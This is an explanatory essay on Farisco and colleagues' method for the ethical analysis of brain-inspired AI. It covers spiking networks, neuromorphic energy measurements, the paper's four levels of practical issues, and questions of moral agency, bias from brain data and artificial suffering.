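# Michele Farisco and Human Brain Project colleagues on the ethical analysis of brain-inspired AI

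## The paper, its authors and what counts as brain-inspired AI

In *A method for the ethical analysis of brain-inspired AI*, Farisco, Baldassarre and colleagues (2024) ask whether anything is ethically unique about brain-inspired AI. Brain-inspired AI is artificial intelligence whose design deliberately copies some feature of how brains are built or work. They conclude that it raises new foundational issues and some new practical ones, and that it worsens some problems that other AI also raises.

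The authors use "practical issues" to mean the technology's effects on daily life, which they sort into four levels. Foundational issues, which they also call "fundamental", concern whether building brain-inspired AI is justified at all and how it affects basic moral notions such as that of a moral agent. They call their method heuristic because it helps users find ethical issues but leaves the verdicts to them. They think it also works for AI in general.

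The technical survey *Brain-inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats ethics mostly as a matter of fairness and transparency, and the brain as a source of help. It suggests that people have cognitive and social strategies for keeping their biases in check, and that AI designers might learn from these. Farisco and colleagues worry instead that a machine modelled on the brain could pick up the brain's faults.

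### The authors and the Human Brain Project

Farisco and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on arXiv in May 2023, and *Artificial Intelligence Review* published it in May 2024. ChatGPT was a few months old when the preprint appeared, and the paper's account of what AI cannot do reflects the state of AI at that time.

Four of the nine authors study the brain or build machines that imitate it. Gianluca Baldassarre and Emilio Cartoni work in a laboratory of computational embodied neuroscience at Italy's National Research Council. Mihai Petrovici, of the physiology department at the University of Bern, works on brain-like chips, and Sacha van Albada is a computational neuroscientist at the Jülich Research Centre and the University of Cologne. The other five come from ethics and the social study of technology. Michele Farisco and Arleen Salles are neuroethicists at Uppsala University's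 Centre for Research Ethics and Bioethics. Antonia Leach, Achim Rosemann and Bernd Stahl are affiliated with the Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility at De Montfort University in Leicester. Rosemann also works at Exeter, in a centre for the study of the life sciences, and Stahl also works in computer science at Nottingham.

Farisco wrote the manuscript and supplied the general ideas, van Albada helped to develop them, and everyone revised the manuscript. Many of the technical examples come from the scientists' own research (by Petrovici, van Albada or Baldassarre), which makes them more precise than ethicists alone would probably have managed. But this also means that a good part of the evidence for the potential of brain-like chips comes from people who build them.

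The Human Brain Project (HBP) funded all nine authors. This EU programme, which ran from 2013 to 2023, combined neuroscience with computing and brain-inspired technology. It involved more than 500 researchers and cost about 600 million euros, roughly 5% of which went to social science and the humanities. The neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux and the philosopher Kathinka Evers, who first led the project's work on ethics and society, write in their preface to Bitsch's anthology *Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (2023) that the HBP made ethics part of the research, whereas other large brain projects include it more narrowly, as a regulatory activity. They are describing their own achievement, but the project did place social scientists and neuroethicists inside its scientific teams, with Stahl as ethics director and Salles in charge of neuroethics in the last phase. One would expect such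 an arrangement to produce papers written jointly by philosophers and chip researchers.

Evers is not one of the nine authors, but they thank her for comments and credit the split between foundational and practical ethics to her 2007 article. Her field is neuroethics, the study of the ethical and philosophical questions that brain research raises. In an interview with Richard Marshall, she divides it in two. Applied neuroethics covers the ethics of brain imaging, cognitive enhancement and drugs that act on the brain. Fundamental neuroethics examines what knowledge of the brain's architecture and evolution can add to our understanding of personal identity, consciousness and moral judgment. Evers thinks the applied work cannot go well without the fundamental work. For example, before doctors debate the ethics of "communicating" by brain scan with a patient in a vegetative state, someone has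 to work out what the scan shows and what "communicate" means in such a case. Farisco, Salles and Evers (2018), in *Neuroethics*, defend this approach as particularly fruitful.

In 2024, Farisco and his colleagues adopted Evers's division but changed the questions in it. Evers's fundamental questions start from neuroscience, such as how far facts about neurons can explain moral thought. Farisco and his colleagues start from a technology and ask why anyone should build it and how its existence would affect ideas that people already hold.

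### Two earlier versions of the method

Farisco, Evers and Salles had already tried out a two-level analysis on AI in general in *Towards Establishing Criteria for the Ethical Analysis of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They begin by clarifying the word "intelligence", because they think much of the ethical argument depends on it. The biologist Gerhard Roth defines intelligence as behavioural flexibility and a capacity for innovation, both of which serve survival. AI researchers similarly speak of adapting to an environment and achieving goals in it. Farisco, Evers and Salles think the difference lies in where the goals come from. An organism has needs and attaches value to what it encounters, which is roughly what they mean by emotion, while an AI system has no needs and attaches no value to anything.

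They then apply this to healthcare and education, chiefly childcare. A carer's empathy directs attention to needs that a checklist would miss. A patient may fear a medicine despite knowing that it will help, and the physiological measurements an AI monitors will not reveal that fear. They also argue that people can reach counterintuitive conclusions that AI cannot. For example, someone who is crying is probably in pain, but may instead be crying from joy, or may be a baby with no other way to ask for something. They conclude from these cases that if people consider a feature ethically valuable in a job and AI lacks it, that lack must be addressed before AI replaces a human, however intelligent the AI is.

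The argument about inference is dated, because language models now easily offer the less obvious explanations of a crying face. The argument about emotion has lasted better, because it depends on whether the carer feels anything, which skill at naming feelings does not show. The authors also anticipate the reply that robots can simulate emotion well enough for a child or an elderly patient. They answer that simulation raises the further question of whether it is permissible to deceive the people in one's care.

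At the theoretical level, Farisco and his colleagues ask whether moral notions that people reserve for living things could apply to AI. They hold that a moral agent must be able to choose and behave autonomously, and that only something with interests has a claim to moral consideration. In their judgment, AI in 2020 had neither this ability nor interests, so it was not a moral agent and nobody owed it moral consideration. They also worry that people who watch machines take over "human" activities may come to doubt what is special about being human.

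Two years later the same three authors proposed a procedure for testing concepts of this kind, which Farisco summarised in March 2022 on Uppsala's Ethics Blog. The user first asks whether a notion such as autonomy can be attributed to AI at all, then whether it calls for ethical evaluation, and finally what its ethical significance is and what norms follow from it. This order is meant to keep users from drawing ethical conclusions from a term before checking whether it applies. If a company calls its delivery robot autonomous and means only that nobody is steering, the word gives the robot no claim to the respect that people owe to one another's choices, and the user can drop that line of argument at the first step. Who is responsible for an accident is a separate question that remains open. Farisco hoped that the procedure would curb both hype and disproportionate worry. The three authors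 borrowed it from neuroethics partly because different research communities usually pursue neuroethics and AI ethics, as Salles and Farisco (2024) observe in *Neuroethics and AI ethics*.

Farisco and his colleagues cite neither of these articles in the 2024 paper, so readers have to infer the connection from the content. They keep the two levels from the 2020 article and add the fourfold sorting to the practical level. They do not repeat the three steps from the 2022 article as a procedure. They still begin with a concept, but they now start with "brain-inspired" instead of "intelligence", as in the earlier work.

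### Saying what a system copies from the brain

Anyone applying the method has to first describe exactly what the system takes from the brain. Farisco and colleagues start with a broad definition, under which AI is biologically inspired if it is compatible with current knowledge in biology. They find this useful as an introduction but too loose for an engineer to work with. Under their narrower definition, a system is biologically inspired when its architecture and functioning include biological constraints that make specific parts of it biologically realistic. Brain-inspired AI is the branch of biologically inspired AI that takes its constraints from brains, while other branches borrow from evolution, immune systems or the collective behaviour of animals.

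This definition doesn't require anyone to rebuild a whole brain. There is also no single standard brain to copy, since brains differ between species and between individuals, and regions of one brain differ from each other. Any "principle of the brain" therefore comes from averaging or selecting, and whoever selects needs criteria. The designer must also say which level of organisation the system copies. Farisco and colleagues list molecules, cells, small circuits, large circuits and behaviour, and they doubt that all of these matter equally for AI.

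Much of the technology in the paper copies the neuron, a cell that receives signals from other neurons through junctions called synapses. Each signal slightly changes the voltage across the neuron's membrane, and the change soon fades. If enough signals arrive close together, the voltage crosses a threshold and the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that travels along its output fibre to other cells. Spikes are all-or-none, so a stronger input makes a neuron fire sooner or more often but does not produce a bigger spike.

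Each unit in an ordinary artificial neural network multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes on a number. In a spiking neural network, the units send brief pulses, and each unit has a voltage that builds up and leaks away over time. A common textbook version is τ · dV/dt = −V + I, where V is the voltage above its resting value, I is the input in the same units, and τ sets how slowly the voltage leaks. When V reaches a threshold, the unit sends a pulse and V drops back to zero. The timing of pulses carries information because two pulses that arrive together may make a unit fire when the same two pulses, further apart, would not.

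Spike-timing-dependent plasticity is a learning rule that neuroscientists have observed in living synapses, the connections between neurons. A synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires a few milliseconds before the receiving one, and so may have helped to make it fire, but weaker if the sending neuron fires just afterwards. The change is smaller when the gap is longer. The basic rule is local, meaning that it depends only on the activity of the two neurons the synapse joins.

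Neuromorphic hardware imitates the brain in the chip itself. A conventional computer keeps its memory apart from its processor and uses time and energy moving data between the two, a limitation called the von Neumann bottleneck. A synapse avoids this problem because its strength both stores a memory and acts directly on the passing signal, so neuromorphic chips often put memory and processing in the same place. Some also replace calculation with a physical process. To reproduce a voltage that decays exponentially, a digital chip calculates the decay step by step, whereas an analog neuromorphic chip can charge a capacitor and let it discharge. Farisco and colleagues reserve the word "simulation" for the calculation and "emulation" for the physical process.

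Brain-like hardware and brain-like software can be used separately. An ordinary computer can run a spiking network, though slowly, and engineers have run conventional image-recognition networks on neuromorphic chips. Calling a product "brain-inspired" without saying which part is brain-like tells an ethicist very little.

AI can also be brain-inspired to different degrees. A designer may borrow only one mechanism, such as spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or build on a detailed biological model, such as the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 to describe how currents through a nerve cell's membrane produce a spike. The authors use the spike to show that more detail is not automatically better. Spikes might not be necessary in silicon, because copper carries signals better than cell membranes do. The same may also be true of the gradual fading of a signal in the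 receiving neuron. A signal that switched sharply on and off might serve a network better, and neurons may lack it only because their electrophysiology makes it hard to produce. An engineer who copies such features could therefore be copying workarounds for biological limits. The authors still think that codes based on the timing of spikes may have advantages over more conventional signalling, though nobody has yet established how well these codes scale to large applications.

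Backpropagation is the standard way of training deep neural networks. After the network produces an answer, the training program measures the error and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. Each weight w then changes by −η · ∂E/∂w, where E is the error and η a small step size. In a brain, a synapse deep inside the network would need precise information about an error that shows up only at the far end, and neuroscientists have long doubted that real neurons could deliver it. Farisco and colleagues judge exact backpropagation unlikely in the brain. Yet systems trained with it have matched or beaten humans at specific tasks, so a method can produce brain-like results even if the brain doesn't use it. The authors add that the question is still open, and they cite a good deal of work on how neurons might achieve something close to backpropagation.

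It is hard to say how brain-inspired a given system is. Farisco and colleagues point out that the answer depends on the level at which one examines it. A network's units may behave much like neurons while the network computes something that no brain computes, because the same neuronal behaviour can support different computations. Quite different circuits can also produce the same activity.

Farisco and his colleagues conclude by comparing brain-inspired AI with "traditional AI", but by their own account traditional AI already draws heavily on the brain. The artificial neuron of the 1940s was based on the all-or-none signal, and deep networks were based on the layered organisation of the sensory cortex. If there is a continuum, the claim that brain-inspired AI raises *new* issues requires a point on it where the new issues begin, and they do not identify one. Someone assessing a particular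 chip or program will have to name the system they are comparing it with and say which borrowed feature makes the ethical difference.

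## Listing the practical issues at four levels

Once users have described what a system copies from the brain, they can list the practical issues it raises. Farisco and colleagues start from a distinction that applies to any technology. Intrinsic issues are inseparable from how the technology works. Extrinsic issues arise when people deploy it, and include its effects on society, the relationship people form with it and the legitimacy of its goals. The authors then sort practical issues into four levels, which can be put as questions:

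- Operational: does the issue come from how the AI works?
- Instrumental: does it come from how people use the AI?
- Relational: does it come from how people see the AI, and themselves in comparison?
- Societal: does it concern the social and economic costs and consequences of developing and using the AI?

A model that needs personal data for training raises an operational issue, because it threatens data protection by its nature. A company that carelessly uses a biased model to select job applicants raises an instrumental issue. The operational level roughly matches the intrinsic issues, and the other three levels match the extrinsic ones. Farisco and colleagues discuss the legitimacy of goals under foundational ethics rather than giving it a level of its own.

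One factor can appear at several levels. Lower power use is an operational benefit, but it may also make systems cheaper and so give more people access to them, which is a societal benefit. Farisco and colleagues call the first effect "proximal" and the second "distal". Their sorting is not quite consistent, since they treat environmental impact as societal for AI in general but as operational for brain-inspired AI. The inconsistency matters little if users write down the whole chain of causes, because they will then find the same issue whichever level they file it under.

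To tell whether an issue is special to brain-inspired AI, users of the four questions also have to ask whether the risk comes from copying the brain, from greater capability or from the label "brain-inspired". A risk that comes from capability will arise with any equally capable AI, whatever its design. Most of the risks that Farisco and colleagues list are of this kind.

### How copying the brain affects the machine

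The main operational benefit is lower power use. Keeping memory next to the processing saves energy because moving data often takes more energy than the arithmetic, and analog circuits don't have to calculate a fading voltage step by step. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*, the neuromorphic computing researcher Oliver Rhodes says processors can also save power by sleeping until a spike arrives.

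Farisco and colleagues also expect faster optimisation, because developers have fewer options to search through if a design has to respect known facts about the brain. But they list this narrower search as a risk too, since it may exclude the option that would have worked best.

They illustrate this with the point neuron, a simplified model that treats the whole cell as a single point with one voltage. Real neurons receive inputs through branching fibres called dendrites, and different parts of these can be active at different times. A synapse on a dendrite can therefore respond to local activity there as well as to the firing of the two cells it connects. Some learning rules need this local signal, and without it a network may be worse at learning hierarchical representations, such as edges that form shapes, which in turn form objects. Developers who chose point neurons at the start may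 not realise that this is why their network has stopped improving.

The authors give two more examples. Some networks search for solutions partly at random. If their designers leave out the brain's rhythmic oscillations, or the short-lived changes in its synapses, these networks can become overconfident in one answer and stop searching for others. A network also needs some form of memory that lasts as long as the signals it has to learn. If all its activity fades within a fraction of a second, it will have difficulty connecting the beginning of a spoken sentence with the end.

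Such omissions are harder to correct once they are built into a chip. Rhodes says that keeping memory close to the processing restricts which algorithms a chip can run. In *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026) describe a neuromorphic chip that runs its neuron models as software on 152 small processors. They used it for a form of backpropagation that they call hard or even impossible on neuromorphic chips with dedicated digital cores. A flexible design like this makes it easier for developers to correct an early mistake.

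This risk does come from copying part of the brain. Any faults inherited from the brain would be just as specific to brain-inspired AI, but Farisco and colleagues name none in their table of practical issues. Users therefore have to work out which ones a given system might have.

### Measurements of energy use

Farisco and colleagues say only that brain-inspired AI "may" need less power, citing laboratory results from 2022 and earlier. Newer measurements are mixed, partly because researchers compare different things.

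Some studies compare one spiking network on several kinds of hardware. In *An FPGA-Based Spiking Neural Network for Spatiotemporal Pattern Learning and Classification* (2026), a spiking network used 0.5 millijoules per sample on a reconfigurable chip. The same model used 5 millijoules on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for AI, and about 8.1 on an ordinary processor. But someone who owned a GPU would probably not choose a spiking network for it. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) compares a small spiking language model with a GPT-2 model of similar size on the same GPU. By a rough estimate, the spiking model used 2,848 millijoules per token (a word or piece of a word), and GPT-2 used 905. GPUs are built for large, regular matrix calculations, which the spiking model's step-by-step voltage updates are not.

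A fairer test compares a spiking network with a conventional network that can do the same job. Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, do this with a mathematical model of energy use. They pair each spiking network with a conventional "twin" that can represent the same values. For example, a neuron that may fire at each of five time steps can produce zero to five spikes. Those six possible values fit into three bits, so the twin uses three-bit numbers.

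The spiking network replaces multiplications with additions, but has to do them over several time steps. Its computation is cheaper roughly when

T · s < k · (1 − γ)

where T is the number of time steps, s the average share of steps on which an input spikes, k the energy of a multiply-and-add divided by that of an addition, and γ the share of the twin's values that are zero and can be skipped. Yan and colleagues then add the cost of moving data. Each spike makes the chip fetch a connection's weight again, whereas a conventional network typically fetches it once. On typical neuromorphic hardware with five time steps, they find that the spiking network wins only if inputs spike on fewer than 5.7% of steps. This works out at about 0.3 spikes per connection for each calculation.

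*Sustainable AI* (2025) reaches a similar break-even point of about 0.4 spikes per connection, using a different energy model and an image-recognition network. Better-optimised implementations favour conventional networks even more. *STEP* (2025) is a platform for testing spiking versions of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. In its tests, the spiking transformer needed slightly less energy for computation than a conventional one with low-precision numbers, but more in total when memory access was included.

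Scholze and colleagues report that a language model running on SpiNNaker2, a brain-like chip, used a measured 65 millijoules per run, against 1.19 joules on an Nvidia A100 GPU, but took eight times as long. Both machines handled one request at a time, which leaves much of a large GPU idle. In tests of single network layers, SpiNNaker2 used about a twentieth of the GPU's energy on one layer, but four times as much on a large matrix-matrix multiplication. Because the data no longer fitted on the chip, most of the time on the matrix layers went into moving it to and from external memory, a bottleneck that neuromorphic designs are supposed to avoid.

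Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, estimate that a language model with 370 million parameters would use 405 millijoules per generated token on Intel's neuromorphic chip. Two conventional models of similar size used between about 720 and 1,200 millijoules on a small Nvidia device. The estimate rests on a preliminary implementation, and the model on Intel's chip was also weaker, averaging 39.6% on six language tests compared with 51.1% for a Qwen model used for comparison. For reading a long text, the same brain-inspired model used less energy per token on a large Nvidia H100 GPU than on Intel's chip.

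Moving data on and off the chip can also use enough energy to cancel the saving. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), SpiNNaker2 clearly beat conventional processors on the spiking computation, but used ten to a hundred times as much energy as they did to communicate with the hardware.

The energy benefit is therefore most plausible for small systems, such as sensors, that handle one input at a time and are often idle. None of these measurements covers a leading AI model in a data centre, where a saving would matter most for the climate. Scholze and colleagues, who built SpiNNaker2, say that demonstrations of neuromorphic hardware lag behind mainstream AI.

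### Crime, trust and power

At the instrumental level, Farisco and colleagues hope that brain-inspired AI will work where traditional AI is less suitable, for example where energy is scarce or a system has to keep learning while in use. They worry that the same abilities could help fraudsters.

Their more unusual worry is "brain-based crime". Building brain-inspired AI may teach researchers more about how brains work, and criminals might use this knowledge for "brain hacking", unauthorised access to people's mental states or influence over them. The risk comes from studying the brain, although other neuroscience could produce the same knowledge. A criminal would also need a way to record or influence the victim's brain activity, and Farisco and colleagues don't describe one. An assessor could reasonably give this risk little weight for a chip that recognises gestures and more for a system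 that processes signals from a brain implant.

The relational issues depend most on the label "brain-inspired". Farisco and colleagues suggest that people who know a system is modelled on the brain may feel more empathy for it and so be more willing to use it. This could reduce unreasonable fear of technology. It could also lead people to trust the system too much, because many see the brain as a model of efficiency and may not know how little of it the system copies. Brain activity also depends on the rest of the body, which a chip leaves out. Whether greater willingness to use a system is good depends on how reliable the system is.

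Farisco and colleagues illustrate misplaced trust with people who treat ChatGPT as trustworthy in the way a person is. But this example counts against a special role for the label "brain-inspired", because people can trust ChatGPT for conversing like a person, whether or not they have heard that its design was inspired by the brain. The authors cite no experiment on the label itself, although one would be easy to run. Researchers could give two groups the same system, call it "brain-inspired" for only one of them, and compare how often each group accepts the system's mistakes.

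They also expect brain-inspired AI to unsettle beliefs about human uniqueness, because people may take it as further evidence that humans are not exceptional. The label "brain-inspired" could matter here too, but a machine that does something people thought only humans could do may have the same effect without the label.

At the societal level, Farisco and colleagues argue that brain-inspired AI could make products cheaper and more democratic but could also concentrate power. If brain-like chips use less energy, more hospitals might be able to afford a clinical tool, and users might run AI on their own machines without sending sensitive information to a cloud provider. But developing the technology takes money and specialists from several fields, which some countries and public institutions cannot afford. Companies that can afford it may then charge for access, as OpenAI does with the paid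 version of ChatGPT. Farisco and colleagues acknowledge that this problem isn't unique to brain-inspired AI, but think brain-inspired AI will make it worse.

Both predictions could come true, because a chip can be cheap to run and expensive to develop. The benefit also depends on a chip's efficiency, whatever its source. Stevens (2026), in *Power-efficient inference chips let enterprises own AI hardware*, reports that chips for running trained models now fit into air-cooled company server racks, so firms can own the hardware. That extends ownership beyond the cloud providers to other companies, but not necessarily to the public.

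Farisco and colleagues list benefits beside risks without estimating how large or likely each one is. A funder therefore can't use their table to judge whether lower energy use outweighs a greater concentration of power. The table also leaves out the possibility that cheaper AI would lead people to use so much more of it that total energy use rises.

### Two cases: language and continual learning

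Farisco and colleagues apply the four levels to natural language processing and to continual learning (learning new things during use) combined with an understanding of context. They expect brain-inspired AI to improve both abilities.

| Level | Language: benefit | Language: risk | Continual learning: benefit | Continual learning: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | More efficient processing | Harder to test, so faulty output may go unnoticed | More autonomous and adaptable systems | Less transparent systems |
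| Instrumental | Easier to use, in more situations | Unethical data processing, such as breaches of privacy | Usable in more contexts | Less control for users |
| Relational | More positive attitudes | Hype, misplaced trust and unease at machines that seem almost human | People see AI as reliable | People feel insecure or less able than AI |
| Societal | Cheaper and more accessible | New forms of economic exploitation | More advantage from AI in different contexts | AI replaces people, even in creative work |

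The language case reflects the AI of 2023 and early 2024. Farisco and colleagues call ChatGPT "brittle and fragile" and say it learns only from text. They argue that language models have limited and distorted knowledge because they lack a body and a multisensory picture of the world. They hope that spiking designs will help. They mention a "spiking neural unit" that brings the dynamics of biological neurons into deep learning, and a method that lets deep spiking networks learn while they run.

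Conventional AI has since gained much of what Farisco and colleagues thought was missing. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Google models that handle images and sound as well as text. The Google DeepMind page *Gemini* also lists models for video and robotics. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) presents a Google system that generates interactive worlds in real time, with sound and simulated physics. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents a leading general model for complex coding and analysis. These systems are no longer text-only, though they don't explore the world through a body of their own as a child does.

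No developer of a leading model has announced a spiking or neuromorphic design. According to Hugging Face's *Gemma 4 31B* page, one of the Gemma models feeds text, images and sound into a single transformer. *Brain-inspired Artificial Intelligence* defines brain-inspired AI broadly enough to include attention, the method transformers use to give different weights to different parts of the input. Under that definition, transformers and nearly all other current AI are brain-inspired.

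Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpikingBrain2.0*, built a five-billion-parameter language model that uses a form of spiking. They made it by converting Qwen3-4B, a standard transformer, on ordinary GPUs. Across general tests, it keeps more than 95% of the original's performance on average. In simulations of neuromorphic hardware, the spiking version needed a little over half the power of a version with eight-bit arithmetic. The model's command of language comes mostly from the transformer, so the risks that come with that ability already existed before the conversion to spiking.

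This applies to the whole language column. A system that accepts almost any sentence as a command is hard to test, because nobody can try them all. It threatens privacy if it picks out sensitive information well, and it threatens the jobs of journalists and programmers if it writes well. All of these risks come from capability, and conventional models already pose them.

Continual learning has a closer connection to the brain. Farisco and colleagues discuss robots with artificial "intrinsic motivations" such as curiosity, which lead them to seek out knowledge they lack, much as children do in play. They also discuss networks that learn continuously from their surroundings, without separate phases for training and use. The operational risk is that such a system's parameters keep changing, so it may behave differently a month after a safety test. Any AI that keeps learning after its release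 poses this problem, whatever its learning rule.

Brain-like hardware could nevertheless make the problem worse. Scholze and colleagues found that SpiNNaker2 used 31% of the energy a GPU needed for each step of training a spiking network. If training takes so little energy, manufacturers could build it into home devices. Farisco and colleagues say local processing improves privacy because users don't have to send their data to a company. But the company would also be unable to see what the device had learned or notice that it had become unsafe.

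## Asking what brain-inspired AI is for and what it assumes

The four levels help users find the effects of a system that somebody has already decided to build. In the second half of the method, Farisco and colleagues question that decision. They ask what people want to achieve with brain-inspired AI, then examine the ideas behind it, such as the belief that the brain is a good model for AI.

### What people want from brain-inspired AI

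The main goal of brain-inspired AI is to improve traditional AI. Farisco and colleagues mention better information processing, more capable robots, and more effective applications in fields such as banking, defence and medicine. They ask what "improvement" means and whether it takes account of different social groups, other cultures and non-human beings.

Farisco and colleagues give the example that people from more individualistic cultures may put privacy first when they use AI, while people from more collective cultures may put collective security ahead of individual rights. Suppose an engineer builds a low-power chip that lets a street camera recognise faces without sending any images elsewhere. Someone who puts privacy first would probably call this progress, but someone who puts security first might prefer a camera that sends every face to the police. Measuring the chip's accuracy and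 power use won't settle their disagreement, so the developer has to say which values "improvement" stands for.

Farisco and colleagues cite no survey for this example, but Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*. They asked 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people to imagine an ideal future AI, such as one that manages a home, and to choose between pairs of descriptions. Among the Chinese respondents, 76% preferred an AI with autonomy to one with little autonomy, compared with 48% of African Americans and 28% of European Americans. For an AI with feelings and emotions, the figures were 82%, 44% and 24%. The survey was exploratory and didn't cover privacy or security, so it doesn't confirm Farisco and colleagues' example, but it does suggest that groups differ on what would make AI better. About a quarter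 of the Chinese respondents preferred little autonomy, though, so a developer can't infer what users want from their nationality.

These results also bear on the goal of making AI more autonomous by reproducing the motivations, emotions and values behind human decisions. Farisco and colleagues ask why more autonomy would be better and how it would affect people's own autonomy. They suggest that people who deal with autonomous machines may feel that the machines limit their own freedom to decide.

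Some researchers mainly want knowledge. They hope to discover how the brain perceives, moves and thinks, and to learn more about it by applying the same principles in AI. The ethical question is whether these principles include the ones behind moral reasoning. If they do, Farisco and colleagues think it is logically possible for a machine to reason morally. They add that copying the basis of empathy might make AI friendlier.

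*Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* (2023) proposes basing machine ethics on the brain's own processes, because abstract principles are harder to pin down. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) cites several related projects, including a brain-inspired model of empathy that Feng, Zeng and Lu applied to a rescue task. But a designer could know how a brain produces empathy without knowing when empathy is a good guide. People tend to favour their family and their own group, and an AI that faithfully copied human empathy might do so too. To decide which parts of human empathy to keep, the designer would need an ethical principle of the kind that the 2023 proposal was meant to avoid.

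The most ambitious goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a broad, human-like range of abilities. Farisco and colleagues ask what kind of generality people have in mind and why they want it. They doubt that copying the brain alone would produce AGI, since the body and the environment also shape general intelligence. They also warn that an AGI with the cognitive abilities of humans but not the emotional and social ones could be dangerous. That may be right, but emotions also motivate a good deal of human cruelty, so adding them wouldn't necessarily make the system safe.

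### Whether the brain is the right model

Farisco and colleagues use the term "epistemic risk" for the possibility that the brain is not the best model for AI. This could be because researchers don't know enough about the brain, or because the brain has limits of its own.

Farisco and colleagues suspect that people model AI on the brain partly out of self-centredness. The brain is the only intelligence people know well, so they struggle to imagine another kind and assume that AI should resemble their own. The paper quotes Jeff Hawkins, who found it "obvious" that people must understand the brain before they can create intelligent machines. It also discusses Hole and Ahmad's proposal that AI should respect constraints from neuroscience until researchers understand what intelligence is. Farisco and colleagues reply that Alan Turing had already criticised this thinking. His imitation game tests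 a machine through conversation and does not require a theory of intelligence first.

Farisco had made the argument about self-centredness in a December 2021 post on Uppsala's Ethics Blog. He warned against turning a legitimate technical effort into one more "narcissistic, self-referential" model of the human being, and wrote, without giving examples, that earlier models of this kind had not been ethically or politically harmless. He also acknowledged the pragmatic reply that the brain is in many respects the most efficient intelligent system known in nature.

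This reply is a good reason to copy particular features of the brain, but not to treat the brain as the standard for AI in general. Brains use little energy and learn from few examples, so an engineer who wants either of those things has reason to study how brains achieve them. Self-centredness may explain why people find the approach attractive, but that doesn't show that it works badly. Funders can test for the bias by asking what the same money would achieve if spent on conventional AI, which Farisco and colleagues consider a key question for public policy. A chip designer can answer the charge of bias by pointing to measured energy savings, but not by saying only that the brain is the best intelligence we know.

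Farisco and colleagues worry that AI could inherit the brain's faults. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, however, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) call humans "an attractive model for AI safety" because people cope well with unfamiliar situations, explore the world safely and cooperate. They concede that humans also wage war and show systematic biases, and that a naive copy of the brain would reproduce its weaknesses along with its strengths. They therefore propose that researchers isolate and copy useful properties, such as robust perception and the ability to work out what others are thinking, and leave out the known pitfalls.

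Selective copying works only if the brain's good properties can function without the rest. Mineault and colleagues say it is very hard to forecast which properties of the brain matter for safety. As with the point neuron, designers may unknowingly leave out something that a useful property depends on. Copying more of the brain reduces that risk but makes them more likely to import its faults. Neither paper offers a way to determine in advance how much to copy.

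### Whether a copy could be a moral agent

Farisco and colleagues describe a moral agent as someone who can tell right from wrong and choose which goals to pursue. They put their argument about moral agency as a series of questions, but it can be set out like this:

1. Humans are moral agents because they have certain features, such as particular cognitive or emotional abilities.
2. Brain-inspired AI could replicate those features.
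3. Anything that has those features is a moral agent.
4. Therefore, brain-inspired AI could be a moral agent.

Farisco and his colleagues leave all three premises partly open. They say there is wide agreement that the brain plays a crucial role in moral agency, but that people still debate whether moral agency is mainly a cognitive or an emotional ability. Philosophers also disagree about what any kind of agency requires. On a traditional view, it requires only intentional action towards a goal. Harry Frankfurt thought that persons also reflect on their motives and care which ones move them. A machine that pursues goals might meet the traditional condition but not Frankfurt's.

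Farisco and colleagues thought human-level brain-inspired AI "far-fetched" and considered the AI of their time too narrow to raise the issue of replication. They discuss the possibility anyway because they want ethics to anticipate problems. Their point about narrowness is less true of the leading models of 2026.

The step from having the features to being a moral agent is the most disputed. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) contrasts two views of agency. On the "mechanistic" view, which it finds common in AI research, the ideal AI agent simulates a perfectly ethical human. The paper objects that nobody can hold such a simulator accountable. The "volitional" view rules out treating AI as a person, and the paper recommends studying AI as the product of political processes instead. If accountability is part of moral agency, a machine could fully reproduce human moral reasoning and still not be a moral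 agent.

Farisco and colleagues also ask whether a successful copy would show that humans have no unique moral identity. Such a copy would show that moral agency isn't exclusive to humans, but people would still be just as responsible for what they do. The practical danger is that a company could blame its machine for harm the company caused.

### Bias from the choice of brain data

Since there is no standard brain, developers who fit an AI system to brain data must choose whose brains to use. Farisco and colleagues give the example of a system calibrated on adult brains rather than young ones, which differ in their dynamics and in how readily they change. They ask whether such choices could introduce biases that other AI doesn't have.

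In *Is artificial consciousness achievable?*, Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024) give some evidence of how much these choices could matter. They report that about half of the connections in the adult human brain form after birth, over roughly 25 years, and that brain imaging shows striking differences between people who can read and people who cannot. A model fitted to data from literate adults would therefore include some effects of schooling, and its developers might mistake them for features of the human brain in general. Salles and Farisco describe a similar problem in neurotechnology, where data from homogeneous populations can distort what researchers regard as normal brain function.

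This risk comes from copying the brain. It is greatest for systems fitted to recordings from particular people and lower for chips that copy only the way neurons signal in spikes, since their design takes very little from any individual brain.

### Artificial consciousness and suffering

Farisco and colleagues discuss artificial suffering mainly as a possible public fear. If people think a person is essentially a brain, they may assume imitating the brain means imitating everything human, including the capacity to suffer. The paper cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who has argued for a global moratorium on creating artificial experience, but it doesn't examine whether the fear is justified. The capacity to suffer is a separate issue from moral agency, since a newborn can suffer and people have duties towards it, although it isn't responsible for anything.

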